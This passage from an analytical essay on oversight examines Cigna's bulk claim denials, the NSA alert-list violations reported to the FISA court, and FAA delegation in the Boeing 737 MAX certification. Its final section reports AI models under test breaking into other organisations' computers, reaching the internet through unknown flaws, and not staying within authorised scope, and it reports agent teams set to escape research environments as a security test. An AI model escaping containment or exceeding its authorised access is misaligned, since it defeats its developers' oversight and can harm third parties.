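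Johann Laux offers a less pessimistic reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful motives, and suggests treating them as democracies treat other holders of power. Overseers would serve limited terms, make important decisions collectively, give reasons and answer to someone else for their work. These safeguards may help against carelessness or bad motives, but they would do less where overseers lack the information to recognise an error.

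A test of whether reviewers recognise errors has to measure how often they reject good outputs as well as how often they reject bad ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from a general readiness to object. Suppose one reviewer rejects 60 per cent of unfair recommendations and 10 per cent of fair ones, while another rejects 60 per cent of both. The second reviewer's decisions are unrelated to whether a recommendation is fair, even though both reviewers catch the same share of unfair ones. The Joint Research Centre's participants resembled the second reviewer in that they followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often.

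### Cigna's bulk denials

In the United States, many state insurance rules expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, March 2023) describes how the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis codes. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

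At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the doctors spent 100 hours in total on the 300,000 claims. They may have reviewed a few carefully, but even if they had spent all of that time on two-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only 3,000 claims, or 1 per cent.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. The last point is correct, though a patient could still be left with the bill. Cigna's description of the tool also doesn't answer the main question of what the doctor's signature added. A doctor may have nothing to decide if the rule is that a certain test is never covered for a certain diagnosis. But if the question is whether this patient needed the test, the codes may leave out the reason, and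 nobody could find it in a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

Patients could appeal, which might have corrected some errors, but the journalists reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of them to do so. A low appeal rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Patients who did not appeal may have accepted that the denial was correct, or decided that a small bill was not worth the effort.

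Customers sued Cigna in several courts. In the California case *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims in March 2025 but allowed others to proceed. One of the remaining claims was that Cigna broke the terms of its health plans by letting an algorithm decide medical necessity, when the plans left that decision to a medical director. At that stage a US judge assumes the customers' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

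California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. It also applies to reviews after treatment.

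### From the file to the reviewer's judgement

Under California's rule, a computer log can show whether the doctor opened the clinical history and for how long, but not whether the doctor considered it. Courts can also use records to check the other outward features of a review. Contracts and protocols establish who had the authority to change a decision, and training records give some evidence of competence. Messages show whether anyone heard the affected person before the decision, and the files show how often reviewers overrode the machine.

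A court can only infer whether the reviewer's judgement made a difference, because no file records what the same reviewer would have decided on different facts. If Uber's team had dropped a fraud flag after a driver proved that a closed road had caused a detour, the recorded reason for the reversal would be strong evidence that the driver's account mattered. A bare total of reversals would be weaker evidence. A court-appointed expert could test the reviewer more directly by planting faulty cases among the sound ones.

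Deterrence is even harder to prove in court. If engineers remove a crude fraud rule because they expect the reviewers to reject its results, the reviewers have protected drivers who never appear in any file. A company could offer earlier versions of the rules and the engineers' messages as evidence.

When courts cannot observe something directly, the law decides which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. But companies can learn to supply any feature that courts accept as a sign of real review. The fourth Uber driver lost because an interview had taken place. If a short call before each dismissal satisfied a court, a company could make the call every time and still dismiss everyone the software had flagged.

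## Court supervision of the US telephone-records programme, 2006 to 2009

The Amsterdam judges ruled against Uber because it gave them too little evidence of what its reviewers did. The judges supervising a secret US surveillance programme received a detailed report each time the government asked to renew the programme, but for more than two years a central part of those reports was false.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on US government requests to spy for intelligence purposes. Its eleven judges, who also sit in ordinary federal courts, work in secret and usually hear only the government's side. On 24 May 2006 the court first ordered phone companies to give their call records in bulk to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what the callers said or who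 they were.

The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the government obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *NSA admits wrongly adding 16,000 phone numbers to ‘alert list’* (2013) reports that some outside lawyers were surprised the judges accepted every American's phone records as "relevant".

### The limits on searching

Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse the government's request. The court had approved the programme anyway because officials swore it was vital to national security and the government proposed strict limits on access to the records.

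The most important limit was that analysts could search the archive only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the starting number was linked to one of the terrorist groups named in the order. One of seven NSA officials had to approve the search. The computer then listed every number in contact with the first, the contacts of those numbers, and a third round of contacts. If each number had 50 contacts and none overlapped, one approved number would lead to 127,550 others, so a mistaken approval could expose many people.

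The court renewed its order about every 90 days, and each time the NSA had to report how it had applied the limits. The court could stop the whole programme by refusing to renew the order. But it had left the NSA, the agency it was supervising, to decide which telephone numbers to search.

### The alert list

Before the first order, the NSA had developed an automated process that compared incoming call records with a list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff. It then applied this process to the records it received under the order. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explains how the process worked. When a listed number appeared in a new call record, the system alerted staff. If the number was approved, the system could automatically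 trace its contacts in the archive. If not, a supervisor first had to decide whether it met the court's standard.

On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or 11 per cent, were approved. The court's orders prohibited comparing the other 15,900 with Americans' call records, but the system was doing so every day.

NSA staff believed that the orders allowed this, because the standard applied to access to "archived data". Within the agency, that phrase covered only records already in the database that analysts searched. An NSA lawyer approved the procedures on 25 May 2006, the day after the first order, and added a reminder that the standard applied to searches of the archive. Walton wrote that the agency's interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive a record, so this interpretation would have let it avoid the standard whenever it liked.

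The orders did affect how the agency used the archive. Staff divided the alert list into approved and unapproved numbers so that only approved ones would trigger automatic tracing. The NSA also reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the programme and found none based on tracing that started from an unapproved number. This was the agency's own finding, but it suggests that staff followed the limit where they thought it applied.

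### How a false report passed every check

In April 2006, before the first order, the NSA inspector general's office suggested that the order describe the alert process. The staff responsible did not adopt the suggestion, so the court first read about the process in the report filed with the first renewal application.

The NSA lawyer who drafted that report in August 2006 misunderstood how the process worked. The lawyer sent the draft to colleagues and asked them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". The main reviewer on the intelligence side thought the description was legally correct, because nobody had authorised tracing from unapproved numbers, and assumed the lawyers had checked it. On 18 August Judge Malcolm Howard asked an NSA witness to affirm that the report was accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge, and the witness did.

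Later reports repeated the description until December 2008, through about ten renewals. They also misstated the list's size, because staff took the figure from a separate record of approved numbers.

| | What the NSA reported | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | 3,980 numbers, all approved or in direct contact with an approved number | Most numbers on the list were not approved |
| Late 2008 to January 2009 | 27,090 numbers, with the same assurance | 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935 were approved |

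The judges relied on a witness, who relied on a report. The report's author and its main reviewer each thought the other had checked it. Alexander named eleven employees who knew, or may have known, that the list contained unapproved numbers. Five were on the distribution list for the reports, though he cautioned that they had not necessarily read the reports.

Other overseers missed the problem too. In September 2006 the inspector general's office judged the NSA's controls adequate and in several respects stricter than the order required. Its auditors had assessed the design of the controls but had not fully tested whether staff followed them. They recommended regular checks that officials had approved the phone numbers analysts searched for. But staff had told the office that every number on the alert list was approved, and its review concentrated on searches of the archive. Justice Department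 lawyers attended at least eight oversight sessions before January 2009, and the NSA found no sign that anyone had raised the issue.

These reviews added little protection because most of them examined searches of the archive and accepted the agency's description of the alert list. A small test of the list would almost certainly have exposed the error. In January 2009, 89 per cent of the numbers on the list were unapproved, so a random sample of two had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one unapproved number. An inspector could have checked whether each sampled number was approved without understanding the rest of the system.

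### What came out in 2009

At an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009, Justice Department lawyers asked how the alert process worked. The answer did not match what the agency had been telling the court. The lawyers confirmed the discrepancy by email and notified the court on 15 January. The NSA tried to remove the unapproved numbers but loaded the wrong list, and on 24 January it shut the process down.

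Besides the problem with the alert list, 31 analysts searched the phone records over five days in April 2008 using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. They did not know they were searching the court-ordered records. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to those records deliberately. Even so, two analysts searched with another 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and January 2009.

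On 17 February the government told the court about its corrective measures and asked it to leave the order unchanged. The next day, a system-wide review that Alexander had ordered found a second automated tool, which had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The government then reported a technical fix and again argued that the court need do nothing more. Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV*, a legal commentary, points out this pattern of new violations followed by new assurances.

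Alexander said "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture, which he thought had probably contributed to the inaccurate reports. Walton considered this gap a continuing danger, because it meant that no one inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying. The court and, to a large extent, the people who were supposed to inform it lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

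In his order of 2 March, Walton found that the NSA had violated the limits on access so often and so systematically that "this critical element of the overall BR regime has never functioned effectively". BR stands for business records, the legal category that covered the phone records.

### Approval of each search

Walton let the collection continue. The government had repeatedly said the programme was vital, and he thought stopping it would be imprudent, though he was not convinced by the evidence of its value. In nearly three years, the programme had produced 275 reports identifying 2,549 phone numbers, and the government cited three preliminary FBI investigations that had resulted. Walton replied that opening a preliminary investigation was not in itself very significant.

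Instead, he barred the NSA from using the records for intelligence unless the court approved each search. The government had to name the phone number and give the facts that justified suspicion. It could search without prior approval only to counter an imminent threat to life, and then had to explain the search to the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Technical staff could still use the records to check the data and test fixes.

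Before the government could ask for normal access again, it had to finish reviewing the whole system and report any further violations. The government had described its safeguards, but Walton also asked for evidence of how they performed, in the form of a sworn statement that staff had tested the technical fixes and shown that they worked.

Three days later, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *FISC Order BR 09-01* (2009) repeated Walton's finding about the failed safeguard but renewed the collection. His doubts about further violations proved justified. On 30 April the NSA reported more breaches, including access by analysts who had no authorisation, according to a summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which collects court documents. Walton renewed the programme again on 22 June with additional reporting duties, according to the Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT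 ---- (Walton, J.) (June 2009)*. The government submitted the results of its review in August, and in September the court let NSA officials resume approving numbers themselves.

The events of 2009 resemble a natural experiment because the main thing that changed was the court's information. Between 2006 and 2008 the court already had the power to restrict searches, but it did not act against the alert list because it did not know what the list contained. It imposed the new restriction 46 days after learning the truth, so the false reports had very probably kept it from acting earlier.

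Because each search needed approval, the judges' decisions directly affected which numbers analysts could use. But the judges still depended on the NSA for the facts about each number, and they could hardly have handled thousands of requests a day. The requirement therefore made sense as a temporary measure while the agency worked out how its own system was operating.

### Mistake or disregard

The government maintained that the errors were unintentional and that it had reported them itself. It argued that nobody should be punished for contempt of court, because NSA staff had followed their lawyers' advice and nobody had deliberately misled the judges. Alexander added that staff had always been forthcoming with overseers. He also pointed out that the agency could lawfully collect intelligence on the unapproved numbers under other powers, and that those numbers were associated with the groups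 the court's orders covered. Walton had raised the possibility of contempt in January, but his March order imposed no penalty for it.

When the government declassified the documents in September 2013, Forbes described them as showing illegal surveillance of thousands of phone numbers. The national security blog emptywheel traces the alert-list problem to the NSA's use of a list built for communications collected overseas to search the court-ordered phone records. Analysts needed only a valid foreign-intelligence purpose for the overseas communications, but a manager had to approve each number for the phone records.

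The NSA said it was unsurprising that its lawyers had approved the alert process, because the process resembled the agency's practice elsewhere. Walton replied that, if so, the noncompliance came from a decision to treat the telephone records like any others, not from a misunderstanding of the word "archived". The government later conceded that the NSA had in several instances handled the records like its other collections, without enough regard for the court's special requirements.

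The documents support the government's claim that nobody set out to deceive the court, at least about the alert list. Its claim that it reported the errors itself is accurate but flattering, since the alert process had been breaking the rules for 32 months before Justice Department lawyers asked the right question. Motive made little difference to the court's influence, because an honest mistake in a report left the judges as badly informed as a lie would have. Motive mattered more for the remedy, because the threat of punishment can discourage lying but cannot make people report accurately on a system they don't understand.

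### Approving 99 per cent and changing 24 per cent

When the programme became public in 2013, critics called the court a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99 per cent of the government's applications. Walton (2013), by then the court's presiding judge, explained in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the figure covered only final applications.

The government usually submits a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it, often asks for more information by phone, and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff then tell the government how the judge is inclined to rule. The government can then add information, accept narrower terms, ask for a hearing or drop the application. If it drops the application before final submission, the statistics don't count it as a refusal.

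Walton reported that from July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted. The apparent override rate is therefore about 24 per cent if one counts these changes, but less than 1 per cent if one counts only refusals of final applications. Walton cautioned that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

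The Japan Times' *U.S. spy court lists changes it forces in surveillance requests* (2013) says that the court released the figure to answer its critics. *FISA Court* (2013), a press release from the office of Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, presents it as proof that the court was not a rubber stamp. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the number was "practically useless" unless one knew what kind of changes the court had demanded. KBIA (2013), a public radio station, noted that the same letters could support a charge that the court worked too closely with the government, because court staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week. Walton had added that in quieter periods they met only once or twice a month.

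The change rate is better evidence of influence than the approval rate, because it counts cases in which the court's involvement changed something. But Vladeck's objection is sound, because Walton's figure combines changes to the information in an application with changes to the powers the court granted. Adding a paragraph of justification may leave the surveillance unchanged, while removing a phone line from the order protects whoever uses it. The figure also omits requests that officials never drafted because they expected a refusal. The applications that passed unchanged are as ambiguous as any other approvals.

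Walton compared the court's record with that of judges who authorise wiretaps in criminal cases. From 2008 to 2012, those judges turned down 5 of 13,593 requests, an approval rate of 99.96 per cent. The comparison shows that such rates are normal for this kind of work, but it does not show whether either group reviewed the requests well.

Neither of the court's own rates would have revealed the problem with the alert list. According to Walton, staff spent more time on applications for the bulk phone records than on ordinary ones, because the court had always required detailed information about how the NSA was carrying out the programme. If the judges read the earlier applications just as closely, they were still reading a false description. A reviewer may catch every fault that appears in an application but miss all those the applicant leaves out. A rate based on the court's files does not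 separate the two kinds of fault, so only comparing the reports with the working system can show how often omitted faults are caught.

### The end of bulk collection

A leak by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in June 2013 exposed the programme to people who had never had a chance to object to it. One result was a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch. *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* recommended ending the programme. According to Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Bulk Collection of Customer Phone Records Unlawful*, the board found that the collection went beyond what Section 215 allowed and that another statute barred phone companies from handing over customer records under Section 215 orders.

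These objections went further than Walton's in 2009. He had asked whether the NSA was keeping to the limits, and had accepted the court's earlier rulings that the collection was lawful if it did. Restoring the court's control over searches therefore had not addressed whether the collection itself was lawful.

In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a system in which the phone companies kept the records and the government needed the court's approval for each search term. The government had needed similar approval in the months after Walton's order. The NSA still received records it was not entitled to, and it attributed this to technical irregularities in data from the companies. In 2018 it began deleting all the call records it had obtained under the new system, and in 2019 it stopped using the system.

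## Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The surveillance court depended on the NSA for facts, but its judges made their own rulings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, relies on aircraft manufacturers for many of its rulings as well as for facts. It authorises a manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether their own company's designs meet the rules.

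On 8 March 2017 the FAA approved the first model of Boeing's 737 MAX. One of these aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times a sensor failed, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, traces how that software passed certification.

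### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with each applicable rule, and the FAA has to find that it does. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the FAA can amend the old certificate. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

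The FAA has delegated some certification work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a programme, fully introduced in 2009, under which it authorises a company to appoint the people who act for the FAA. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these representatives, and its managers and advisers handled most of their communication with the FAA, partly so that the agency's engineers would receive fewer queries.

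The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk items and keep the critical or novel ones. The committee cites figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general on how the division changed for the MAX:

| | 2013 | November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification tasks | 87 | 91 |
| Delegated to Boeing | 28 (32%) | 79 (87%) |
| Kept by the FAA | 59 | 12 |

The final share was not unusual, since four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. A regulator may also have good reason to delegate tasks as it becomes familiar with a design. But these figures count trivial and vital checks equally, so it matters which tasks the FAA delegated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, reports that the FAA first kept and then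 delegated some safety documents, including those related to MCAS.

### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

To compete with a more efficient Airbus, Boeing fitted the 737 with larger engines, which it had to mount further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, the engines' thrust could push it higher. In one steep test turn, the pilot also felt the control column's resistance decrease, which FAA rules do not allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS lowered the nose without a command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

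Boeing built the MCAS software to satisfy an FAA certification rule, so the FAA had influenced the design before anyone reviewed MCAS. The rule was meant to make the aircraft easier to handle, but Boeing's way of meeting it introduced a new danger.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the software. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorised representative agreed. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to regulators and called it new. That may be true, but the inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings presented it as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited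 conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not examine it closely.

This resembles deterrence, since the employees expected the regulator to look harder and acted in advance to avoid it. But they changed the description of the software, not its design. Fear of an overseer prevents faults only if fixing a fault is easier than making it less noticeable.

### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing later found that the MAX needed more help at low speed to meet the rules on handling near a stall, when the wings lose lift. In March 2016 the two senior managers of the MAX programme approved a version of MCAS that could move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from about 0.6.

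Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual, explaining that it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Three FAA offices had a reason to know about the redesign:

| FAA office | Its part in the certification | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training requirements and accepted the change to the manual | Did not know of the redesign until after the first crash |
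| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised the work delegated to Boeing, including MCAS | Did not know of the redesign until after the first crash |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in flight tests | Knew, because the redesign affected the tests, but did not tell the other offices |

Boeing did not update the certification plans that the change affected, and the FAA's training specialists had no reason to reconsider the manual. Boeing also did not revisit its assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Several authorised representatives knew of this test between 2015 and 2018. No rule specifically required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found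 no evidence that any of them did.

Some representatives noticed the weaknesses that later proved fatal. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, another questioned whether pilots could counteract them. Boeing colleagues decided that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The FAA did not hear about either concern.

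On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings and triggered MCAS. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

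### Tracing who decided

No airline could have put the MAX into service without the FAA's certificate. Finding out whose judgement settled the design of MCAS requires tracing the decision back from that certificate.

The FAA had delegated the certification of MCAS to Boeing, and the office supervising that work did not know about the redesign. Boeing's representatives were responsible for compliance, but they had not passed on their colleagues' concerns. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign, but he told the committee that at the time he did not know MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. People lower down in Boeing therefore made the choices that mattered most, after considering the problem and deciding that it broke no requirement.

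The FAA signed the 737 MAX's certificate, but tracing how the aircraft came to be certified leads to a few engineers at Boeing. It also shows where someone with authority could have intervened had they known more. Tracing it this way depends on surviving emails and witnesses' memories, and Congress had to obtain some 600,000 pages of records to do it.

### Missing information

Three explanations for the FAA's failure are common, and the evidence for them is of different kinds.

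The evidence that the FAA lacked information is strongest for MCAS. Two offices did not know of the redesign, and the simulator result never reached the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have required an issue paper, a document for working through an unusual design question. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. This is expert judgement after the event, but it identifies which step the missing information prevented.

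Boeing was only partly responsible for the gap in the FAA's knowledge. The FAA's own flight-test staff knew about the redesign, so one conversation between offices could have closed part of it. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published in February 2021, reports that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

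The months between the crashes partly test this explanation. The offices that had not known about the redesign learned of it after the Lion Air crash. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 that did not mention MCAS, and Boeing described the software to airlines three days later. The FAA grounded the MAX only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and Canada had acted. The surveillance court, by comparison, restricted the NSA's searches 46 days after learning the truth. Better information was therefore not enough to make the FAA use its strongest power, though officials may have believed that a warning to pilots would suffice until Boeing corrected the software.

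### Lack of expertise

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers, roughly one for every 62 authorised representatives, and six of the engineers were senior. Two technical staff were assigned to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with little experience of judging airworthiness. In a February 2016 email, one of Boeing's representatives wrote that there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)".

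PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the international review found the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. The passages the House committee quotes from the review are more cautious, saying that there "may be" too little depth of experience and that engineers may have lacked technical insight because they were not involved. The second point implies that any lack of expertise may have been partly a result of delegation. Engineers who seldom examine a design in detail have less chance to learn what to ask about it, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost practice at the work they had to take over.

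More experienced engineers could still have missed a redesign that nobody reported to them, but they might have asked how far MCAS could move the tail and what would happen if its sensor failed. Lack of expertise therefore helps explain why the information was missing for so long, although the evidence cannot show how much difference better staffing would have made.

### Managers who overruled their specialists

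The committee's evidence for the third explanation comes from other parts of the MAX and from another aircraft. Fragments of a broken engine could sever the cable that controls the MAX's rudder, and FAA rules require manufacturers to minimise such hazards. In 2016 FAA management offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design, but at least six FAA specialists refused to agree to it. A panel of engineers and managers agreed with the specialists in January 2017, as did the board that had set up the panel. FAA management found the design compliant against the recommendations of at least 18 FAA officials.

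Boeing's 787 provides two more examples. In February 2019 the FAA office supervising Boeing rejected the removal of copper foil that protected the wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision a week later. By then Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil. In the earlier case, a former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated staff, who decided against it. The FAA required a steel container after battery fires grounded the aircraft in 2013.

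In these cases the specialists had the information and the expertise, but their judgement did not determine the outcome. Managers may legitimately overrule specialists, who can be too cautious, but the committee found no persuasive answer to the objections about the rudder cable. The battery case is the most damaging to the managers because the agency later adopted its engineer's proposal.

An FAA survey completed in 2020 suggests that such cases affected morale. Of the respondents in the certification service, 56 per cent thought that external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to take the wider survey replied, though, and the most dissatisfied may have been more likely to reply. Across that survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

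None of this explains the approval of MCAS. The committee describes no FAA specialist who was overruled after objecting to the redesigned software, and the specialists responsible for it did not know it had changed. The rudder cable and the lightning protection played no part in either crash. The third explanation is well supported as an account of how the FAA treated Boeing, but MCAS was approved mainly because the specialists lacked information and, less certainly, because a lack of expertise kept anyone from looking for it.

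### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities around the world delegate some certification work to manufacturers, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best and modern aircraft are too complex for a small agency to check alone. As an invented example, if each of Boeing's 1,500 representatives spent only a tenth of their time on FAA work, their combined time would equal 150 full-time jobs, more than six times the number of engineers in the office that supervised them.

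Delegation's defenders can also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than ten million flights a year. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told foreign regulators that there had been one fatality in ten years, across 90 million flights and 7 billion passengers.

The record is good evidence that a system that delegates heavily can be very safe. It is weaker evidence about delegating the certification of new designs, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also keep flights safe, and many of the aircraft flying in those years had been certified before companies began appointing their own representatives. The figure also excludes the two MAX crashes, because it counts only deaths on US airlines.

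Under the older system, the FAA delegated without giving a company so much control over its delegates. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior MAX managers told the committee they did not consider such pressure a significant problem.

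### What the FAA did afterwards

The grounding lasted 20 months. As the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains, the agency set up an independent team of specialists to evaluate the redesign of MCAS, and it treated the single sensor and the repeated activations as safety issues that Boeing had to resolve. The FAA clearly still had power over Boeing, since it could keep the company's best-selling aircraft out of service for so long. But Boeing retained some influence over the review. The original certification had relied on a mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure, and a Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of those reaction times.

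In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve the people companies appoint to act on the agency's behalf, and it forbids companies from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on certain novel and critical features. These rules would have covered MCAS almost exactly if they had applied in 2016. However, the duty to disclose still depends on the company's honesty and on someone at the FAA understanding what the company reports.

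Two months after the law passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight structure could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations, but accepting recommendations is also a procedure, and the agency's later decisions are a better test of whether its oversight changes outcomes.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA then barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month, and in October 2025 it raised the limit to 42.

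The limit meant that Boeing needed the regulator's consent to expand production, but for more than a year it did not directly restrict output, because quality problems and a strike kept Boeing below 38 aircraft a month. It began to do so only in 2025, when the factory reached that rate. Boeing may have improved its work earlier because it knew it would need approval to expand, or because airlines and investors were demanding the same improvements. Production figures alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

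The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated to Boeing. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA inspectors then had to certify each aircraft themselves, though they could still miss faults, as they did with the missing bolts. Their inspections also could not have stopped MCAS, because it was part of the approved design.

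In September 2025 the FAA returned to Boeing some of the power to issue airworthiness certificates, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff issuing them in alternate weeks. This arrangement could provide a comparison that was missing before the crashes. If FAA inspectors regularly found defects that Boeing's staff passed in similar aircraft, their judgement would be affecting which defects are caught. But Boeing knows which weeks are the FAA's, and if it prepares aircraft more carefully for those weeks, the inspectors will find fewer defects because their presence has improved Boeing's work.

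## AI developers' oversight of their own systems in 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to train, test or release. By contrast, the FAA lets Boeing's staff do much of its checking but can still ground an aircraft. In the summer of 2026, two of the AI companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic, disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Their reports and the inquiries that followed show when staff saw a warning and when they acted on it, so it is possible to check whether several of the procedures changed a decision.

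### Pauses and a shelved release

In August OpenAI announced that, for the latest models it meant to release, it was pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, and the extra work had delayed its research at significant cost.

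In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. Some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The pause therefore changed the environment in which the models were trained, as well as delaying the work.

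Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

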